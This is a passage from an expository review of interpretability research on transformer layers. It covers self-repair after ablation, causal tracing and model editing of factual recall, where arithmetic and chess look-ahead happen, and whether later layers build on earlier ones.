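McGrath and colleagues expected that removing a block would lower the top token's logit by at least the block's direct effect, because later layers might also need its output. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. In one example, after they replaced the attention output in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more to the top token's logit. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered that logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, such changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of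 a network during training, so dropout cannot explain the effect. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components, in which case a network that can withstand the loss of a layer would have an advantage.

A model can compensate for a removed component without any other component taking over its work. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 1, removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The 0.7 difference counts as self-repair, although the later component has only stopped opposing the first.

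Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Part of it came from the final normalisation. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 10, and removing the head slightly reduces the norm of the residual stream. If the final normalisation then scales everything up by 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. They estimated that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all self-repair.

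Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one main explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons responsible for over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually instead of deleting it. A dose λ of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and -1 reverses it. If a later component were an emergency backup, its contribution should stay constant until the signal became weak enough, and then rise. They found that it was close to a straight line:

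contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ (gamma) is the strength and direction of its response. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these had a negative γ, so their response opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. In the cases checked, renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation.

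On this account, most apparent repair happens when an opposition already present in the intact model ends. The opposing components also contribute to the ordinary computation, so that computation is distributed over them too. But Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, and they tested few tasks, so such opposition may be less common elsewhere.

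Other work describes backups that are dormant until something fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the GPT-2 small circuit that chooses between the names Mary and John. Removing its three main name-copying heads reduced the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. This resembles the repaired network in the table, although real backups need not be completely inactive beforehand. When Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from the same circuit, seven followed their linear rule and acted as counterweights.

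Gong and colleagues proved that tests on the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore ablates each candidate with the main heads present and again with them removed, and looks for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect in the second case. It ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also found that ablating a group of connected heads together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone.

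### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to all these experiments is that skipping a layer gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. A model may then fail because those inputs are unfamiliar, even if it did not need the skipped layer's computation. Apparent self-repair may also be a side effect of the intervention, as Rushing and Nanda argue for the part due to normalisation. The objection is weaker against the finding that models keep working, since unfamiliar inputs are more likely to cause errors than to prevent them.

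Researchers can reduce the disturbance by using mean ablation or activation patching instead of zero ablation. They can also hold the normalisation factor fixed or, as Ahmad and colleagues did, keep the altered values within their natural range. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that had a similar effect on the output. After these removals, their method ranked the known backups above other heads only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. A general disturbance therefore does not explain how the method found the backups.

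Brief fine-tuning after layers are removed, called healing, lets the remaining layers adapt to one another. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers other than the last, the model performed poorly at first, but after healing it nearly matched their more careful method. They conclude that healing mainly repairs the mismatch where the layers were cut and does not teach the model new knowledge. In general, though, fine-tuning can also train the remaining layers to do the work of the removed ones, so a full recovery does not prove that the removed layers were unnecessary.

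A loss that persists after fine-tuning is harder to attribute to unfamiliar inputs. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K training problems, using answers from the original models. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5% (79.3% before pruning) and Qwen's from 2.1% to 65.2% (89.4% before pruning), but Mistral reached only 11.3% (46.1% before pruning). More training might have closed these gaps, but a separately released Llama model with half its layers removed scored only 23.9% on GSM8K after retraining on about 94 billion tokens and further fine-tuning.

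## Which computations have been traced to particular layers?

Most models still work after losing a single middle layer, but removing a critical layer can ruin their performance on arithmetic. Researchers usually look for the layers behind a particular ability by studying one narrow task at a time. In several cases they have traced a decisive step to a small part of the network, ranging from one attention head to about a third of the layers, depending on the task and the method.

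### Causal tracing of factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the hidden state at every layer and token position.
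2. Run it again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model will then usually get the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but set one hidden state back to its saved value and let the later layers respond.
4. Subtract the probability of "Seattle" in the noisy run from its probability in the run with the restored state.

Meng and colleagues averaged this difference, called the indirect effect of the state, across 1,000 facts. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the state after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as we would expect so close to the prediction. The strong effect in the middle layers, several words before the answer, was a new finding.

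Because restoring a whole hidden state does not identify the layers that produced it, Meng and colleagues also restored only the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. This recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They then restored hidden states as before, but held the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, so that effect had depended on MLP blocks in later layers. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, which suggests that the relevant MLP computation had already happened. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

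*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the experiment in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and again found that attention at the subject's last token was not decisive for recall. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing in Gemma-2-2B, where the contrast between MLP blocks and attention was largest in layers 3 to 10 of the model's 26 layers.

Under the original hypothesis, from Meng and colleagues, each MLP block in the middle layers adds some remembered information about the subject, and attention in higher layers copies the total to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these blocks could store any given fact equally well. Recall would then be concentrated at one token position and in one range of layers, but distributed across the layers in that range.

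### The editing objection

To test their hypothesis, Meng and colleagues changed facts by editing the weights of a single MLP block. Their method, ROME, treats the block's output matrix W as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject serves as the key, and the product Wk is the value the block returns. To make the block return a new value v, such as one that leads to "Paris", ROME replaces W with

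W_new = W + u (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where u = (v - Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, limits the disturbance to other keys. Edits at the subject's last token generalized best to rephrased prompts when they targeted middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts.

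However, they had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing and editing agree on individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers, including the first and last. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect.

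Larger tracing effects did not reliably predict more successful edits. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at -0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

This result may come partly from how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so success varied little among the other layers, leaving little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

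An edit can succeed at a layer that had no part in recalling the original fact. For example, if the middle MLP blocks together add 6 to the logit of "Seattle", an edit that makes another layer add 10 to the logit of "Paris" would change the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override stored information in this way, and that many layers could store a given fact although only some do.

Successful editing is therefore poor evidence for where a fact is stored, and it can't confirm the results of causal tracing. It doesn't refute them either, since tracing measures which states carry information about the fact during an ordinary run. The experiments that restored states or held outputs fixed are still evidence that the middle MLP blocks play a role.

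The same tracing results also weaken the claim that all facts share one narrow location. Hase and colleagues found that many individual facts in GPT-J had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. When tracing MLP outputs, researchers also normally restore several neighbouring layers together (five in Hase and colleagues' work), so a peak doesn't identify a single layer.

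### Where numbers move during mental arithmetic

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied sums such as "42 + 20 - 15 =" that a model must answer in a single token, without writing out any steps. They wanted to know how late the numbers could reach the last token, where the model predicts the answer. They restricted the computation in Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, in three stages.

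First, they prevented tokens from using information about one another in the early layers. They replaced each token's state with its average over many prompts of the same kind that had the same token in the same position. The state at "42" still represented 42 as the first number in a three-number problem, but contained nothing about 20 or 15. For sums of the form A + B + C, the model remained accurate when they did this for layers 0 to 14, but accuracy collapsed when they also included layer 15.

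Next, from layer 15 onwards, they let only the last token draw information from the others. (Every token could still attend to itself and to the marker at the start of the text.) Performance did not fall. Finally, they reduced the number of layers in which the last token could draw on the others, and found that layers 15 and 16 were enough. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model solved.

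This result shows only that two layers are sufficient, since the full model might normally move the numbers earlier. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore also cut the last token's attention to the other tokens in the full model, one layer at a time. Cutting it in layer 15 greatly reduced performance on all eight kinds of problem they tested, and cutting it in layer 16 did so on all but two. Layer 13 also mattered for problems such as A - B + C, so the two layers do not fully explain every task.

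Only a few heads in layers 15 and 16 were important to the computation. Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in the restricted model and kept 95.5% accuracy on A + B + C. Three of the important heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three numbers.

The arithmetic is harder to locate. The correct answer became clearly readable with the logit lens only around layer 24, several layers after the numbers had arrived, so the calculation could take place in one of the layers in between or gradually across all of them. When Mamidanna and colleagues skipped the first fifteen layers by copying the embeddings forward, the model got none of the problems right, probably because later layers depend on the general preparation that the early layers do.

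The pattern also does not generalize well. The same restricted model correctly answered at most 2% of simple word problems and Python programs, although the full model got nearly all of them right. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the best restricted versions needed seven or eight layers to move the numbers and reproduced only 44 to 79% of the full model's correct answers on two-number problems.

### Layers that mathematics cannot do without

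Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed whole layers one at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the models on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH500, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, reduced accuracy on the maths problems by 60 to 80%. The largest losses on TriviaQA were 10 to 30%. The same layers mattered after different kinds of further training, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

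The damaged models still wrote fluently. One problem asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Qwen and Llama both planned the solution correctly but made calculation errors. Without layer 23, Qwen gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama gave 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5.

Layer 15 is also where numbers reach the last token in the closely related Llama-3-8B, so removing it may stop them from getting there. At layer 18, Nepal and colleagues found that removing the MLP block alone did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, whereas removing attention alone did little. The MLP block may help calculate with numbers that have already reached the last token, although nobody has tested this directly.

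Answer length may partly explain the contrast with factual questions. If a model performs each step correctly 99% of the time, it will complete ten steps without error about 90% of the time. If removing a layer lowers the accuracy of each step to 85%, the model will complete all ten only about 20% of the time. Accuracy on a factual question that needs one step would fall only from 99% to 85%. Length cannot explain everything, because the sums that Mamidanna and colleagues used have single-token answers, and cutting the last token's attention in layer 15 alone still greatly reduced performance on them.

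The TriviaQA results also help to interpret causal tracing. If several MLP blocks each contribute part of a remembered fact, removing one should do limited damage, even if together they are essential. The lack of a critical layer on TriviaQA is therefore compatible with recall spread across a range of middle layers, but not with a single layer that stores most facts.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

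Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It is a 15-layer transformer whose tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and it outputs a probability for every legal move. A player who looks ahead chooses a move by considering the opponent's reply and the move after that. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the network does something similar.

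They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly so that the best move changed, choosing alterations that had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the network's hidden state for one square at a time from its run on the altered board into its run on the original board.

Patching the altered square had the largest effect in early layers. The square where the third move would land became important in middle layers, and the first move's landing square became important in late layers. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares reduced them by only 0.55.

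One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information to where the network uses it. The head often attends from the first move's landing square to the third move's. Jenner and colleagues set this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, to zero. The log odds of the correct move then fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect.

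The rest of the mechanism is less concentrated. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads that attend along the paths of knights, bishops or rooks, spread fairly evenly over all 15 layers. When they blocked information from the third move's landing square in the heads that matched the moving piece, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. The network therefore appears to compute the consequences of a future move in many layers, although it passes information back through an identifiable head.

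The evidence comes from difficult puzzles chosen because they were likely to need look-ahead. It does not show that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions or compares several lines of play.

### Does the chess readout approach the final move steadily?

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a version of the logit lens to the same network. To read out a layer, they set the outputs of all later attention and MLP blocks to zero but kept the later normalisation steps. They then let the readouts play chess against one another and calculated Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength:

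| Readout after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input encoding | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (final) | 2,268 |

The readouts get stronger with depth, but unevenly. Layers 6 to 10 together add 89 points, while the last layer alone adds 598. The ranking of moves changes even less gradually. On 10,000 positions, its correlation with the final ranking was negative in early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, when it rose sharply. The readouts' confidence was about the same throughout, so the network was reordering the moves rather than slowly increasing its confidence in one. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a capture to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice.

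The middle layers also make a substantial contribution, despite this late change. At layer 10, the readout contains almost no information about the final ranking, yet patching one square there can greatly reduce the chance of the correct move. The network already has information about the future move at that point, but not in a form that the output stage turns into a choice. In this respect it resembles the constructed networks, where the logit lens does not show a result until late layers convert it.

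Sandmann and colleagues also found many puzzles where a middle layer's readout had the correct move but the final output did not. In 63.4% of these, the readout was still correct after the last attention block, so only the last MLP block could have changed it. Tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones.

Many of the lost solutions were sacrifices, which the network replaced with quieter moves. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the states at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of a separate set of such puzzles. The final rejection of a move can therefore be concentrated in a single block, even when many layers helped find the move.

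### A circuit of few heads and many layers

The GPT-2 small circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John" is an example of components that researchers have located very precisely but that do not sit close together. Wang and colleagues sorted its 26 attention heads by what they do:

| Task of the heads | Number of heads | Layers (from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that a name is repeated | 3 | 0 and 3 |
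| Record which token came before | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Use those records to find the repetition | 4 | 5 and 6 |
| Steer attention away from the repeated name | 4 | 7 and 8 |
| Copy the other name | 3 | 9 and 10 |
| Copy the name if the main copying heads fail | 8 | 9 to 11 |
| Lower the logit of the name being copied | 2 | 10 and 11 |

These heads are about 18% of the model's 144, but every layer except layer 1 contains at least one. The whole task therefore doesn't count as concentrated, although a single step, such as steering attention away from "John", does because it occupies two adjacent layers.

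### Features that several layers write

All these methods assign effects to a layer, a block or a head, which is awkward when several layers contribute to the same effect. Many researchers describe a model's internal states in terms of features, which are directions that correspond to recognisable properties such as "this text is about a city". They often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a hidden state from a few features in a large dictionary.

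If researchers train a separate autoencoder for every layer, a feature that persists in the residual stream appears in each layer's dictionary. A diagram of the model's computation then shows a long chain of near-copies, most of which only carry the feature forward. If five layers each write a fifth of a feature, no single dictionary contains all of it.

Researchers at Anthropic developed crosscoders to deal with this. A crosscoder reads the states of several layers together and calculates one activation for each feature. It rebuilds each layer's state using a separate output vector for each feature at that layer, so a feature can grow, fade or change direction with depth and still count as one feature.

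A cross-layer transcoder imitates the MLP blocks instead. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output there and at every later layer:

estimated MLP output at layer l = sum, over all layers j up to l, of D_(j→l) a_j

Here a_j contains the activations of the features that read at layer j, and D_(j→l) contains the vectors they write at layer l. (A constant term is left out.) If successive MLP blocks strengthen the same property, the transcoder can represent their combined effect as one feature.

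The simpler description can also hide how the original model works. If layer 5 detects a city and layers 6 to 8 each strengthen that signal, a cross-layer transcoder may represent this as one feature that reads at layer 5 and writes at layers 5 to 8. The diagram would then have a single step, although removing layer 7 from the model would still weaken the signal. Counting the units in such a diagram therefore does not give the number of layers that contribute.

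### Where concentration is clearest

The most precise results concern information that has to move from one token or square to another. For sums and chess puzzles, researchers have found individual attention heads that carry a number or a future move to the position where the model needs it, and cutting these heads' connections makes the answer worse. Because attention is the only route between positions, researchers can test a transfer by cutting a specific connection.

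It is harder to determine what a model does at one position. Causal tracing places factual recall in a range of MLP blocks, and the location varies considerably between facts. Deleting layers shows that arithmetic depends on one or two of them, but not what those layers calculate. Gupta and colleagues found a switch between types of answer in multiple-choice questions, but located it only to a transition near the middle of the network.

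The tasks with the clearest results have short answers and a fixed format, so researchers can change one fact, number or piece and keep everything else the same. Even a small change of format can affect the results, as it did when researchers posed arithmetic as word problems. There is much less evidence that any particular layer is decisive for longer and more varied text.

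## Do later layers build on what earlier layers computed?

In the circuit that chooses "Mary", each stage uses the output of an earlier one. Nobody has mapped circuits for most of the text a model processes, so researchers have looked for composition more generally by testing whether changing one layer's update changes what later layers compute. In the broadest test of this kind, Csordás and colleagues found that later layers usually depend strongly on the first half of the network and only weakly on one another. They also found no sign that harder problems use more layers. Later studies have supported the first result but disagree about the second.

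### The size and direction of updates

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of their results come from ten random GSM8K math problems. They chose mathematics because earlier work had found it the most sensitive to changes in the layers. They repeated the main measurements on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and on three Qwen 3 models, and the latest version of their paper adds OLMo 2.

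They first compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the residual stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention.

Some decline in layers' relative contribution would occur in any residual network. If all updates are orthogonal and equally long, a new update is 32% as long as the residual stream after 10 layers, 16% after 40 and 12% after 70. A model could offset this by learning larger weights in later layers, but most training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. But these effects would produce a smooth decline, not a sharp drop at mid-depth. The drop also varies between models. Later layers in the Qwen 3 models maintained their relative contribution better than those in Llama.

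The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. After the earliest layers, the cosine similarity between an update and the residual stream was mostly negative for the rest of the network's first half, then became positive near the middle. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative value as erasing existing features, a positive value as strengthening them, and a value near zero as writing new ones.

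The cosine between a layer's update and the residual stream can't by itself show whether the layer builds on what earlier layers computed. If the cosine is 0.2, 96% of the update's squared length is at right angles to the stream, so a layer that seems to strengthen existing features could mostly be writing new ones. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses new features when a layer also strengthens or erases old ones.

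### How skipping a layer affects later layers

To test dependence directly, they skipped layers and recorded how the later ones responded:

1. Run a prompt normally and record every layer's update.
2. Run it again without layer s, and let the later layers respond.
3. For each later layer l, divide the length of the change in its update by the length of its original update.
4. Take the largest value over all token positions and prompts.

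They used the maximum because a model might need some late layers only rarely, when a problem requires a deep computation. Suppose skipping a layer changes a later update by 100% at one position in 200 and has no effect elsewhere. The average change is then only 0.5%, but the maximum is 100%. A low maximum is therefore good evidence that no position in these prompts depended much on the layer. A high maximum is harder to interpret, because it could come from one unusual position, such as a first token with massive activations.

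Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B substantially changed the updates made by later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. But skipping a late layer changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one.

Late layers can affect the output without depending on one another if they all use information that was already in the stream. Suppose that by layer 40 the stream contains the information that the Colosseum is in Rome, and layers 41 to 44 each read it and add 1 to the logit of "Rome". Skipping layer 42 lowers the logit by 1, but layers 43 and 44 still add 1 each. If layer 43 instead used a result from layer 42, and layer 44 used the result from layer 43, skipping layer 42 would change both later updates.

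Weak dependence is evidence against composition, but it is compatible with both refinement and averaging. In the earlier example of exponential decay, skipping one of ten steps makes every later step 11% larger, while skipping one of a hundred makes them only 1% larger. With averaging, skipping an update does not change the others. Csordás and colleagues describe the second half as "refining" the prediction, but they do not distinguish refinement from averaging.

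Comparing early and late layers is also complicated because removing an early layer leaves more subsequent layers in which the disturbance can grow. Csordás and colleagues therefore also measured direct effects by subtracting one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without passing the change on. They found a sparse pattern in which certain later layers depended strongly on particular earlier ones, even distant ones. Such pairs could belong to mechanisms like induction heads.

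### Effects on later tokens

In another version of the experiment, they skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured changes only at the tokens after it, so any effect had to travel through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, apart from a few near the top, had almost no effect on the later layers' updates at these tokens. Skipping late layers also affected the predictions for later tokens much less than skipping early ones.

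If late layers computed intermediate results that later tokens could reuse, this test should detect them. The architecture causes part of the decline, because the last layer's update at one token cannot reach any other token in the same pass, and the second-to-last layer's update can do so only through one attention block. But a layer just above the middle still has almost 40 attention blocks after it, so this limit does not explain why the effect declines there.

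Csordás and colleagues also checked this with the logit lens, whose predictions approach the model's final one mainly in the second half of the layers. The overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the model's final top five begins to rise sharply near the middle, at about the depth where layers stop influencing later tokens. This fits their view that the second half works on the current prediction, though the earlier caveat about changes in encoding applies here too.

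*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the same test to protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, and again found that skipping early layers usually disturbed later computation more than skipping late ones. However, in the models that do not generate sequences from left to right, skipping a group of early layers also had little effect.

Qwen 3 32B, a language model with 64 layers, was a clear exception. Its early layers hardly used one another's results from previous tokens. Information from previous tokens began to matter at around layer 40, where a single layer combined features from many earlier layers. The last layers again had little effect on later tokens. So an important part of the composition in this model happens after the midpoint.

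### Do harder problems use more layers?

Within one pass through the network, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In some problems, each step depends on the previous result. A model that solves them by composing these results should use more layers for longer problems and carry out later steps in later layers.

The number of layers a model needs does not always grow in proportion to the number of steps, because it can sometimes work on several steps in parallel, as with the triangle symmetries. Going from two steps to four might add only one round of computation, which would be hard to detect in a network with 80 layers.

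To look for a shift towards later layers, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score:

depth score = (sum over layers of l × e_l) / (sum over layers of e_l)

Here e_l is the importance of layer l, measured by how much skipping it affects later layers or predictions at future tokens. Scores were compared across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across MQuAKE questions that combine different numbers of facts, using 20 random examples for each level or number of facts. The score did not rise with difficulty in the Llama or Qwen models.

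This is evidence against a shift towards later layers, but the score can miss other kinds of adaptation. Suppose an easy problem uses layers 12 to 20 equally and a harder one uses layers 8 to 24 equally. Both have a score of 16, although the harder problem uses almost twice as many layers. If the harder problem started earlier without finishing later, its score would be lower. Averaging over the tokens of a written solution can also hide a difference, because a harder problem may need more written steps without any of them being harder than the steps of an easy one.

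Csordás and colleagues also tested individual prompts by replacing a token's hidden state after a given layer with an average, uninformative state. If the replacement doesn't change the answer, later layers don't depend on that token's state. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers in an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the network. Numbers needed for later steps did not matter for more layers than the others, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model was not composing the steps.

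However, replacing these states shows when other positions stop reading a number, not when the calculation ends. In the arithmetic experiments by Mamidanna and colleagues, the answer became readable only several layers after the numbers had reached the last token. The last token could still combine the numbers in several steps after that. The replacement experiment is therefore evidence against a chain of results passing from token to token in later layers, but not against composition at the last token.

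### Larger models and models trained to reason

A deeper model could use its extra layers for new kinds of computation, or it could do the same work in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden state from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the smaller model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. If the larger model had finished the smaller one's work by layer 28 and then done something new, layers with the same number should have matched best.

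They conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. But the result comes from one pair of models, and it shows which layers match best, not how completely they match. The part that the maps fail to predict could include new computation. Some alignment is also likely at the ends, because the first layers of both models start from the input tokens and the last layers of both prepare a prediction.

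Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They use "effective depth" for the layer where a model seems to change from building features to adjusting its prediction. (D_eff, described earlier, instead measures how similar the hidden states are.) They located this change in three ways:

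- the point where the cosine similarity between updates and stream turns from negative to positive;
- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction drops below half its maximum;
- the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3.

The table gives the results on GSM8K as fractions of each model's depth. The "reasoning" models are the same base models after DeepSeek trained them further to write long chains of reasoning.

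| Size and layers | Cosine: base | Cosine: reasoning | KL: base | KL: reasoning | Overlap: base | Overlap: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 7B, 28 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 14B, 48 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 32B, 64 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth is a roughly constant fraction of the network, with a mild increase in larger models on the logit-lens measures. They find no consistent difference between base and reasoning models. In their view, the reasoning models perform better because they can work through longer texts, not because they compute more deeply at each token.

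They also found little difference between HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a set of difficult high-school maths contest problems. In the 14B base model, the cosine measure was 0.58 on HellaSwag and 0.65 on both sets of maths problems. These tasks differ in much more than difficulty, so both the increase and its small size are hard to interpret. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* reports a different depth profile when models plan over many turns and use tools, which such benchmarks do not cover.

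The measures are unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For the smallest reasoning model, the KL measure gave 0.07 on GSM8K, but 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on AIME24. Depending on which of the three measures is used, the change in the 14B base model comes anywhere from 65% to 96% of the way through. None of the measures tests whether one layer uses another's result, so the evidence on that comes from Hu and colleagues' layer-skipping experiments. In those, the second half of the layers again had much less influence on later computation than the first half.

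### Evidence for adaptive depth

Curth and colleagues ran a more controlled test using family stories. Difficulty depends only on how many relations the model must combine, and the answer is a single token, so the model cannot spread its reasoning over a written solution. They measured computation at that one prediction instead of averaging over many tokens. They suspect that Hu and colleagues did not detect differences because their study averaged over tokens and defined difficulty more loosely.

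In the pretrained models, longer stories often led to later readouts but earlier movement of information between tokens. Curth and colleagues interpret this as limited evidence that the models use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer. Moving information between tokens earlier could leave the depth score unchanged or even lower it, so their result does not directly contradict that of Csordás and colleagues.

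The readout results alone would be weaker evidence, since an answer may become readable sooner only because it starts closer to the top. The easy words in the study by Gupta and colleagues may have settled early for the same reason.

Curth and colleagues found clearer adaptation after fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which here trained only small additions to the attention weights. They scored only the answer token during training and replaced names with labels such as "Person1" so the models could not memorise who was related to whom.

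Full fine-tuning and LoRA both taught the models to solve new stories of lengths seen in training. After full fine-tuning, correct answers to longer stories appeared later in the network, especially in the larger models, while after LoRA they appeared at similar depths regardless of story length. In the patching experiments, however, models trained with either method used more layers to combine information when stories were longer.

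The patching results also suggest that the models combine relations as they appear. Information about early relations moved into the positions of later family words before the story reached its final question. The fully fine-tuned models did this across almost all their layers and sent more information through these intermediate positions. They also incorporated the last relation into the answer first and the first relation last, which is the kind of ordering the composition hypothesis predicts.

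This adaptation made the fully fine-tuned models lose their general language ability and do worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, which were longer than any in training. The LoRA models kept both their language ability and their accuracy on the longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that ordinary language modelling reserves some layers for other work, such as joining word fragments, and that the fully fine-tuned models had no spare layers for longer chains.

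Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps, the later layers seemed to become more important, but on individual problems the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. The model still used the numbers in parallel. The two studies used different models, tasks and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

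### Growing a model during training

Weak dependence between late layers should persist under a different training procedure if it is an unavoidable result of stacking many layers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested models that gain layers as they train. Training begins with four layers. At each stage, the method copies four layers from the middle of the network, inserts the copies there and continues training so that the copies can diverge.

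*On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) introduced the original version, MIDAS. MIDAS copies the middle block because layers were most similar in the middle of looped models, which apply the same weights repeatedly. Kapl and colleagues also developed a variant, LIDAS, that copies the exact middle layers even when they span two blocks.

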